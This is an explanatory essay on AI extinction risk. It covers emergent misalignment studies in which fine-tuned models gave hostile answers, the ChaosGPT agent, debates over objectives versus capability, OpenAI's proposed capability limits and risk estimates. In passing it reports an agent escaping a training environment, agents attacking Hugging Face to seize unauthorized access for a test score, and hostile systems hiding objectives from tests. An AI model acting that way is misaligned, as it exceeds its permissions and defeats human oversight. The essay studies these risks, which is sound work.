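### Hostile answers from trained models

The experiments that come closest to finding a hostile objective concern emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

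The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions, not just a habit of writing bad code.

That could mean that the model had acquired a malicious objective, or only that it had lost a restraint. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined the inside of a model and concluded that training on insecure code erodes the structures responsible for its good behaviour.

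Later experiments reproduced the effect, but it was uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models with thirteen sets of training data. Some models were much more susceptible than others, with no clear relationship to size. Deception increased most consistently. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. The rate also depended on the questions, the judge that scored the answers and the cutoff the researchers chose, so a figure such as 20 percent partly reflects how the test was designed.

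A model can give hostile answers even without extra training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful advice into a model's prompt and then asked it 64 questions, repeating this with ten different sets of examples. Sometimes the harmful advice appeared as demonstrations of how an assistant replies, and sometimes the same words appeared as documents:

| Subject of the advice | Misaligned answers after demonstrations | Misaligned answers after documents |
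|---|---|---|
| Finance | 32.4% | 0.7% |
| Sports | 33.8% | 1.0% |

The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from how the prompt presented the advice. The model seems to have been continuing a pattern rather than revealing a lasting wish to harm people.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how deep the change goes, even after extra training. At first, a small number of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers found that this was largely due to the length of the responses in the training data. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

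To end humanity, an agent would need a much more stable objective, because it would have to make many choices that all served that goal. If a model made hostile choices 20 percent of the time, and each choice were independent, it would make ten in a row about once in 10 million attempts. But real choices aren't independent. A model that reads its own hostile text may produce more of it, as the models did after hostile demonstrations, so the hostility might last through a whole task. The objective would still have to persist across new conversations and through further training.

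Friendly answers are weak evidence too. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described. The model refused, and gave what Thorstad considers the correct moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that such models are less likely to follow a badly worded goal to a terrible conclusion. But the UK AI Security Institute found that a model doesn't always act on its stated view of an action.

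Long records of a model's behavior would be better evidence than its stated opinions. A model with a stable extinction objective would return to it in unrelated tasks, give up rewards for it, and hide it from people who might interfere. None of the experiments on emergent misalignment described here found a model that behaved this way.

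## Whether the objective or the capability drives the risk

Researchers have made models that sound hostile but could not have killed many people. Other AI systems are far more capable and show no sign of having human extinction as an objective. Which kind deserves more worry depends on whether an agent's objective or its capability makes it dangerous.

Torres compares two imaginary worlds. In world X, many technologies exist that could each wipe out the dominant species, but that species is peaceable and compassionate and almost never resorts to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its dominant species is warlike. Torres thinks Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, because a tool destroys nothing until some agent uses it. Counting only the technologies would make X seem much more dangerous.

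That conclusion depends on an assumption about accidents. Torres distinguishes "error" from "terror" and suggests that error is the main danger in X. Suppose X has 100 of these technologies, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does is 9.5 percent a year. If the inhabitants of Y have a 5 percent chance per year of using their single weapon, then X, the peaceable world, is more dangerous. Torres expects that in the real world, far more agents will be capable of causing such a disaster by accident than willing to cause one on purpose.

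AI can be either a tool or an agent. Torres argues that a machine that makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals should be classed as an agent, and notes that most writers instead treat superintelligence as a dangerous technology. Such an agent would still need tools. A less independent system is a tool, so the objective that matters is its user's.

### Four combinations

Crossing objective with capability gives four kinds of agent:

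| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful objective** | ChaosGPT | The agent that could end humanity |
| **Harmless objective** | A chess program | A system that finds cures and does nothing else |

ChaosGPT appeared in April 2023, when an anonymous user took a program that lets a language model work through a task by itself and gave it a list of aims, starting with the destruction of humanity. Another aim, controlling humanity through manipulation, conflicted with the first. ChaosGPT searched the web for weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter, but it put nobody in danger.

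It is a good example of a harmful objective without the means to carry it out, but it is weak evidence of how long that combination lasts. The aims were a few lines of text and the ability came from the underlying language model, so someone could keep the text and swap in a better model. The better model might refuse to pursue those aims, since developers train their models to refuse such requests.

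The table also makes the two properties look more independent than they are. Bostrom's pi calculator has the same objective before and after it starts harming people, yet it moves from the bottom left of the table to the top right. Some objectives are therefore harmless only while the agent lacks the capability to pursue them in a harmful way. A system belongs in the bottom right only if its objective would stay harmless no matter how capable the system became.

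### Blaming capability

One side of the debate holds that an AI's objective hardly matters, because some people already want mass death and lack only the means. If an AI could end humanity for whoever controlled it, sooner or later it would be stolen, leaked or released to the public, and someone who wants mass death would get hold of it. On this view, asking whether the AI would "want" to kill anyone is as pointless as asking whether a nuclear weapon would.

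The Existential Risk Observatory takes a similar position. It criticised much of RAND's study but praised it for focusing on what AI could do rather than on alignment, which means making a system's objectives match what people want. The Observatory considers capability the more meaningful subject for debate. Once AI systems are capable enough to take control, the danger exists whether it comes from a misaligned system or a malicious user.

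This view has the advantage of needing no theory about what goes on inside a machine, since even a sceptic who finds talk of AI objectives far-fetched can accept that terrorists exist. Torres likewise observes that lone attackers with private grievances have done limited damage because their means were limited, and expects them to do more as powerful technology becomes easier to get.

But the argument relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the wrong person will get access. Governments already keep many dangerous things away from the public. If malicious users were the only problem, governments could restrict the most capable systems to carefully vetted people, which might work for a long time. It would fail against a system that had its own objective of causing human extinction, because restricting who can use a system doesn't stop the system itself from acting. The objective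 therefore affects which precautions work, even if capability is the real danger.

The capability view's second assumption is that the system will adopt any objective its user supplies. A superintelligence that refuses to hurt people would not help a terrorist much, and whether it refuses depends on what it is trying to do.

That assumption is more plausible for some systems than others. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can train it further. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that good behaviour can be easier to remove than the ability to reason and plan. If a developer publishes a very capable model with harmless objectives, other people can therefore change its objectives and keep its capability permanently.

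### Blaming the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the best-known defender of the other side, locates the problem in the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell would instead build machines that are unsure what people want (not "settled", in Clark's terms), so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

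If Russell is right, capability only amplifies the effects of an agent's objective. The same ability to run a laboratory could produce a cure or a weapon, and there would be little reason to limit it in a machine that reliably chose the cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The most pessimistic version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human-level ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong ones. They consider building a superintelligence with the wrong goals lethally dangerous, and they expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence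 with anything like present methods.

That argument depends mostly on the word "wrong", which places the blame on the objective. MIRI's researchers still want governments to restrict the capability, because they doubt that anyone will learn to set the goals correctly in time. Their main hope is a "sufficiently aggressive policy response". This is consistent with their diagnosis, just as a doctor may trace an illness to an inherited defect and treat it with a change of diet because no one can yet repair the gene.

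Some dangers remain even with a good objective. An agent that sincerely wants to help can make mistakes, and a very capable agent's mistakes can be very large. OpenAI recently wrote, "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI ..." (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That would be disempowerment, but a perfectly aligned system would presumably keep people alive. Extinction would still require a bad objective or a terrible mistake.

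### Causes that have no separate shares

Defenders of both views tend to write as if either the objective or the capability had to account for most of the danger. Biologists long had a similar dispute about whether genes or environment matter more, and in 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why that question often has no answer.

Lewontin (2006) points out in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that if two men build a wall by each laying bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The wall needs both, and neither man built a particular percentage of it.

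The risk cannot be divided into one share from the objective and another from the capability, because their effects do not add up. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) describes a case where effects do add up, a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force by its own law and add the two, so they can say which contributes more. An extinction objective, by contrast, kills nobody without capability. ChaosGPT had such an objective but too little capability to achieve it. Enormous capability also kills nobody unless someone directs it towards killing or lets it slip that way.

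Suppose, to put numbers on this, that an agent has a probability *p* of having an extinction objective and a probability *s* of succeeding if it has one. The chance that it deliberately ends humanity is

*R* = *p* × *s*.

Imagine that over ten years *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and *s* from 10 to 50 percent. The risk *R* then rises from 0.01 to 0.2 percent, an increase of 0.19 percentage points. How much of the increase is due to worse objectives? The answer depends on which change someone counts first:

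| Order of counting | Due to objectives | Due to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives first | 0.03 points (16%) | 0.16 points (84%) |
| Capability first | 0.15 points (79%) | 0.04 points (21%) |

The arithmetic in both rows is correct. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) describes how many fields split changes in a similar way, using a rule that divides the change in a product into two terms. Averaging the two rows would be a convention for dividing blame and not a discovery about AI, although it would look fair.

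In the example, the risk became 20 times as large because *p* rose fourfold and *s* fivefold, whichever change is counted first. But even this explanation works only if each factor can change without affecting the other. The pi calculator doesn't meet that condition, because making it more capable gives it a reason to kill.

Researchers often try to get around the problem by studying differences. They ask how much of the variation in height between people is associated with genetic differences, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objects that the answer describes only one population at one time. The same is true of AI risk. Suppose the risk is 10 percent for a capable agent with an extinction objective and zero for every other agent. If every agent in a population is capable and half have the objective, all the variation in risk is associated with the objective.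 If instead every agent has the objective and half are capable, all of it is associated with capability, even though the same rule about what causes extinction holds in both populations.

Even if one cause accounts for a large share of the differences in risk, that also doesn't show which change would reduce the risk. Differences in a trait can be entirely genetic in some population, and a simple change in the environment can still transform the trait. Lewontin remarks that inherited disorders of metabolism would otherwise be untreatable. Likewise, even if every difference in danger between today's AI systems came from their objectives, a limit on capability could still remove the danger. Northcott, who extends this criticism, also rejects using such shares to measure how important a cause is.

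### From one agent to a thousand

The number of capable agents matters too. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of having an extinction objective, the chance that at least one of *n* agents has it is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Capable agents | Chance that at least one has an extinction objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The table could support the capability view, because the danger rises even though the objectives never get worse. A defender of the objective view could answer that every chance in the table would be zero if the 0.1 percent were zero. With 1,000 agents, halving either the number of agents or the 0.1 percent lowers the chance from 63 to 39 percent.

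The 63 percent figure assumes that the agents' objectives are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Companies run many copies of a few models, and copies of a model probably share whatever objective its training gave it. If all 1,000 agents were copies of one model, the chance that any had an extinction objective would be only 0.1 percent, but if one did, all 1,000 probably would. With 100 copies each of ten separately trained models, the chance would be about 1 percent, and a hostile model would mean 100 hostile agents. Shared training therefore makes trouble less likely but much worse if it occurs, even though the average stays at one hostile agent in 1,000.

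People who use the agents can also add their own objectives. A thousand copies with a harmless objective have up to a thousand users, so the relevant number may be how many people can get a model to obey them rather than how many models developers have trained.

None of these figures is the chance of extinction, because an agent with the objective still has to succeed. If each hostile agent had a 1 percent chance of success regardless of what anyone else did, the risk of extinction would be about 1 percent with 1,000 independent agents and 0.001 percent with a single agent.

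Other agents may resist, however. Under the earlier formula for a contest between an agent and its united opponents, one agent among 1,000 equals would have a one in 1,000 chance of winning if *m* = 1. The overall risk would then be 0.1 percent, the same as for a single agent that was certain to succeed, because adding agents raises the chance that one is hostile and lowers its chance of winning by the same factor. If *m* = 2, its chance of winning falls by a larger factor, and the overall risk drops to about one in a million.

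So 1,000 capable agents might be a thousand times as dangerous as one, equally dangerous, or much safer. The formula assumes that all the other agents find out in time and are willing to fight. It also ignores the possibility that agents with an extinction objective might help each other, and there is a 26 percent chance that at least two of the 1,000 have one. Defenders help least against a method that does its damage before they can react, so the number of agents matters most for methods of that kind.

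### What people can change

Halving either *p* or *s* halves *R*, and the risk can't be divided into a share for each factor. Asking which one drives the risk is therefore of little use for deciding what to do. Decision-makers need to know which factor people can change, who could change it and what resources that would take.

| What would change | Who could change it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
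| The objectives of AI systems | Their developers | Research and slower releases |
| The capability of the strongest systems | The leading developers together, or governments | Later cures and other lost benefits |
| Who can use capable systems | Developers and governments | Less freedom for users, and more power for whoever decides |
| What the systems can control | Owners of machines and networks | Slower and less convenient work |

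A developer can work on its models' objectives without waiting for competitors, and it gives up little if it succeeds, since customers also prefer systems that do what they want. But developers can't yet confirm that they have succeeded, and good objectives in one company's models don't change the objectives of another's.

Capability is easier to measure than an objective, and limiting it would protect people from both malicious users and unintended objectives. But a limit would also delay systems that would have done only good, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei now accepts some of that delay. He wants to slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can catch up, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

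People disagree about the third row of the table for reasons that have little to do with AI. OpenAI describes two ways to get the balance of power wrong. In one, any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others. In the other, individuals lack broad access to the tools they use to express their freedom, and one company or a few control the economy. Restricting access makes the first less likely but the second more likely.

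In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in a way the table does not: developing new capabilities safely, judging how risky a development is, and holding back when necessary. Judging the risk changes neither objectives nor capability, but without it nobody can tell when holding back is justified, and a company has a hard time convincing its rivals to stop.

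### The proposal to limit capability

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting capability directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that people's control over the future is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

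The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under the proposal, *s* could rise only as developers show that *p* has fallen, or that people would catch a hostile system in time. Suppose society tolerated a risk of one in a billion from a system. If developers could show only that *p* was below one in 1,000, the system's chance of success would have to stay below one in a million. If they could show that *p* was below one in a million, its chance of success could be as high as one in 1,000.

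Showing this by tests alone would be nearly impossible. If testers examine *n* independently trained systems and find no extinction objective, they can be 95 percent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. They would need to test about 3,000 systems to show that *p* is below one in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. Testing one model 3,000 times would not be enough, because its copies share an objective. A hostile system that hides its objective would also pass the tests. Developers would therefore need other evidence, such as an understanding of a model's internal workings or reliable monitoring of what it does. OpenAI's first threshold, for example, would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

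Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to one that didn't. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is harsh but understandable, because a developer that judges its own safeguards can always judge them sufficient. OpenAI can point to some evidence of restraint. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that companies don't fall behind for being cautious.

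To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. Let *L* be the average, over many words, of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. *L* is called the loss, and the perplexity is

e^*L*.

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always guessing among ten equally likely words.

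Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely publish. He agrees that AI systems must not be left to build better AI systems without human oversight, but he objects to basing a limit on loss, for three reasons. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. Companies could easily game it. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, since a company that had reached the limit could put its remaining computing power into that stage, which the limit doesn't cover.

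That last objection is serious for the argument about extinction. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get results on a test. A limit on loss could therefore lead companies to build systems that know no more about the world but pursue objectives more persistently, and it might also make those objectives worse.

Perplexity is also closer to what this argument calls intelligence than to capability. It doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running, what machines they control or whether they still need people to maintain them. A model just under the limit, with a million copies and control of an automated economy, could be more dangerous than a model that predicts text better but runs on a single guarded computer. Limits on access would therefore be needed too, and the owners of factories and power stations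 would have to agree to them, as well as the AI companies.

Even an imperfect limit could constrain people who would never sign an agreement. A group that wanted everyone dead would probably have to use or steal someone else's leading model. If the few leading companies all held back from building stronger models, the group would have none to use or steal until other developers caught up.

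## From a possible pathway to a probability

Saying that something could happen doesn't tell us how likely it is. A tossed coin could land heads, and a person who buys one lottery ticket could win the jackpot. If RAND's heating calculation is right, at least one method would be enough to kill everyone, so extinction is physically possible. But the chance that it ever happens could still be one in ten or one in a trillion.

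Failing to rule something out establishes even less. A student who hasn't tried the division can't rule out that 8,051 is prime, but it is 83 × 97. Similarly, RAND's inability to rule out extinction by a pandemic reflects what the team knew, and some feature of biology may still make such an extinction impossible. Nor does being unable to rule something out give it a 50 percent chance, because nobody can rule out any of a hundred incompatible stories about 2100, and they can't all be that likely.

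Whether the usual argument for AI risk succeeds is therefore "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", as AI Impacts puts it. The answer depends on how many AI systems have bad goals, how far those goals are from people's, how much smarter the systems are than everyone else, and how easily they can cause destruction. Without these quantities, the argument seems to apply to corporations too, since they also have their own goals and can do things no individual can. Corporations haven't ended humanity, so anyone who thinks AI might has to explain how AI differs from them.

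Grace applies this to the pressures that might turn AI systems into single-minded pursuers of a goal. Such pressures may well exist, but nobody knows how strong they are or how single-minded a system would have to be to cause a disaster. Similarly, an engineer who finds rust on a bridge knows that the bridge is getting weaker, but also needs to know the rate of rusting and the load to tell whether it will fall this century.

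### Multiplying the premises

People usually turn an argument into a probability by multiplying the chances of its premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. The systems he considered can make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. The first column of figures below gives his estimates. The other two show the effect of lowering or raising the probability of every premise by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

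| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
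| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.8% | 18% |

Small differences of about 15 points on each of the six premises can produce a large difference in the total if they all go in the same direction. They can separate an estimate of 5.1 percent from one of 0.8 percent, and the lowest total in the table from one more than 20 times as high. A change of the same size affects the total more when the premise is less likely. Lowering a premise from 40 to 25 percent cuts the total by more than a third, while lowering one from 95 to 80 percent cuts it by about a sixth.

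Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high values and got totals from about 1 to 40 percent. He added that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the probabilities of the first two premises could by itself produce much of an increase that size. Companies now sell AI agents and compete to build better ones, so a reader in 2026 might treat both premises as certain. With his original probabilities for the other four, that reader would get 9.9 percent.

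These totals estimate the probability that AI disempowers humanity, which could happen without extinction. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one way an AI could disempower people, but he also notes that an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. To estimate the probability of extinction, each total must be multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if AI disempowers humanity. If that chance were one in five, 5.1 percent would become about 1 percent.

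### Too many steps, or too few routes

Critics of this method object that splitting a claim into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give any premise more than 90 percent, and ten premises at 90 percent multiply to 35 percent, while twenty multiply to 12 percent. When people estimate a later premise, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards would have failed badly, so disempowerment would be more likely than it seems today. If two premises each look 40 percent likely, but the second would be 70 percent likely once the first had happened, the probability of both is 28 percent, not 16 percent.

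Carlsmith knew of these problems and restated his argument with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He also rewrote it as an argument that humanity would avoid catastrophe. The totals agreed, but this is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to his first set of numbers. Using fewer premises is also risky because one broad premise can include several things that all have to happen, without making them obvious.

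Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raises a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the question should be how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it avoids a catastrophe, and that Carlsmith's framing may bias risk estimates downwards. Suppose reaching safety takes five successes, each 90 percent likely given the ones before. The chance of all five is 59 percent, so the chance of falling short is 41 percent. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps tends to make the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety.

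Whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety depends on which outcome needs more things to go a particular way. Lifland's framing is reasonable for disempowerment, because people may have to keep control of every powerful system indefinitely. The long chain fits extinction better, because the agent needs an objective that leads it to kill, the means, enough time, and a method that reaches everybody. A failure at any of these could leave survivors, though this protects people less if the agent can try again.

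The other standard objection is that one chain of premises covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his figure as a lower bound. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI.

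Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include a second route in their formula. "P(doom)" is a common name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, and here it covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and *p*₄ is the chance that, if they don't, nobody can correct the AI when its goals later turn out to be wrong. With all four at 50 percent, the first route, where the goals conflict from the start, contributes 12.5 percent. The second contributes 6.25 percent, a third of the total.

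Adding routes can't raise an estimate without limit. Three independent routes of 5 percent each have a combined probability of about 14 percent. As with the thousand agents, the combined probability is lower if the routes tend to occur together.

Growiec and Prettner also show that people can reach similar overall probabilities for different reasons. Someone who sets every factor to 50 percent gets 19 percent. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives 30 percent to a takeover, 30 percent to bad goals and 50 percent to the last factor, gets 20 percent. Evidence that the technology was further off than expected would greatly relieve the first person, but the second already rules that out. These numbers are only illustrations, because Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts to estimate each factor separately.

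Carlsmith has two general doubts that point towards lower estimates. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. And the people he talks to most about AI risk are mainly people who already worry about it.

### What the surveys measured

Surveys avoid the multiplication by asking for the final probability directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Each participant received one of three similar questions. The most general asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and the third asked about it as a result of human inability to control advanced AI.

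The survey's well-known median of 5 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone, because all three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who puts the chance of disempowerment at 5 percent and considers extinction impossible would give the same answer as one who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and expects no other kind of disempowerment.

Two later studies put nearly the same question to other respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard University, and Kauk (2026) questioned AI systems in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Growiec and Prettner cite a Metaculus forecast about deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes another.

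| Outcome | Respondents | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | Audience at a Harvard event | Published 2026 | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 241 language models | November 2026 | Median 10% |
| Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | Metaculus users | March 2026 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
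| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers'. Nobody can tell how much of the gap came from people choosing to attend the event, the organisers adding the word "unimpeded" to the question, or AI advancing in the more than two years between the two surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of the people in a forecasting survey gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI describes them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

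Expertise in AI may also be less relevant than it seems. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. The chance that everyone dies also depends on epidemics, mines and power grids, which few AI researchers study.

The language models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. But Kauk doubts that the models' answers were independent, since the models had probably learned from published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting the models as 241 more experts would therefore count some of the same human opinions again.

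The Metaculus forecast comes closest to a figure for extinction alone, but its question includes near-extinction. Metaculus users also risk little by predicting survival, because they would not be alive to lose points if they were wrong. Growiec and Prettner also list a much lower p(doom) for superforecasters, 0.38 percent.

The expert panel's answers imply an upper limit on the experts' probability of extinction by AI, although the question was about neither extinction nor disempowerment. If AI killed everyone, everybody alive five years before the end would be dead, so the event would count as a catastrophe under the panel's definition. A consistent expert therefore can't think extinction by AI more likely than such a catastrophe. This means that the median expert's probability of extinction by AI before 2100, if AI progress is rapid, is at most 10 percent. The figure is presumably much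 lower, because a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of people would leave about 7 billion alive.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

A survey records how much people disagree but not which premises divide them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong look for those premises in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives since 2018. They had language models break the guests' arguments into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of incompatible conclusions. The models then looked for the root of each disagreement, a difference that would remain even if the two sides settled their other differences.

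| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present and past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern how AI would behave or what will happen, and only a ninth concern values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. But two human reviewers accepted 196 of the 200 reconstructed arguments without reservation. A separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their disagreements mainly to different views about causes and forecasts.

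The disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures to each new danger, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block attacks by other systems. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that humanity gets no second chance after an existential disaster. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

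The most common argument among pessimists, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would push humanity aside. Ten optimists saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and five argued that AI lacks the drive to dominate that evolution gave humans. Only one speaker argued that an AI would depend on human infrastructure and die out if civilization collapsed, leaving some people alive. The speakers hardly discussed the premises about self-sufficiency and survivors, which matter greatly to whether everyone would die.

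Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts, and research to narrow those about causes. That is reasonable for several of these premises:

- **A path to superintelligence.** People can compare forecasts with what AI systems can do each year. The claim that no path is visible has become harder to defend since many of these interviews. For example, the best AI systems now match professional forecasters. A record of steady progress can't exclude a sudden jump later, however.
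- **Drives without evolution.** Researchers can test whether trained systems seek access or resist correction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evolved drives, and they still sought access that nobody had given them. They did so for a test score, so the attack is weak evidence of a general wish to dominate.
- **Dependence on people.** Anyone can count robots, measure how long they last, and see whether a mine or chip factory can run without staff. This evidence should appear years before an AI system could do without people altogether.

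Observation is much less useful for settling whether people could recover from a serious failure. Each incident that people contain is some evidence that they can contain others of a similar size. But a superintelligence acting against humanity would be a different kind of opponent, and nobody can safely test whether people could contain one. Carlsmith's fourth premise can't be tested safely either, because people could confirm it only by observing a trillion dollars of damage. They could confirm his fifth only after they had lost control, and no observation could settle the sixth, which is a judgement about what makes a future worth having.
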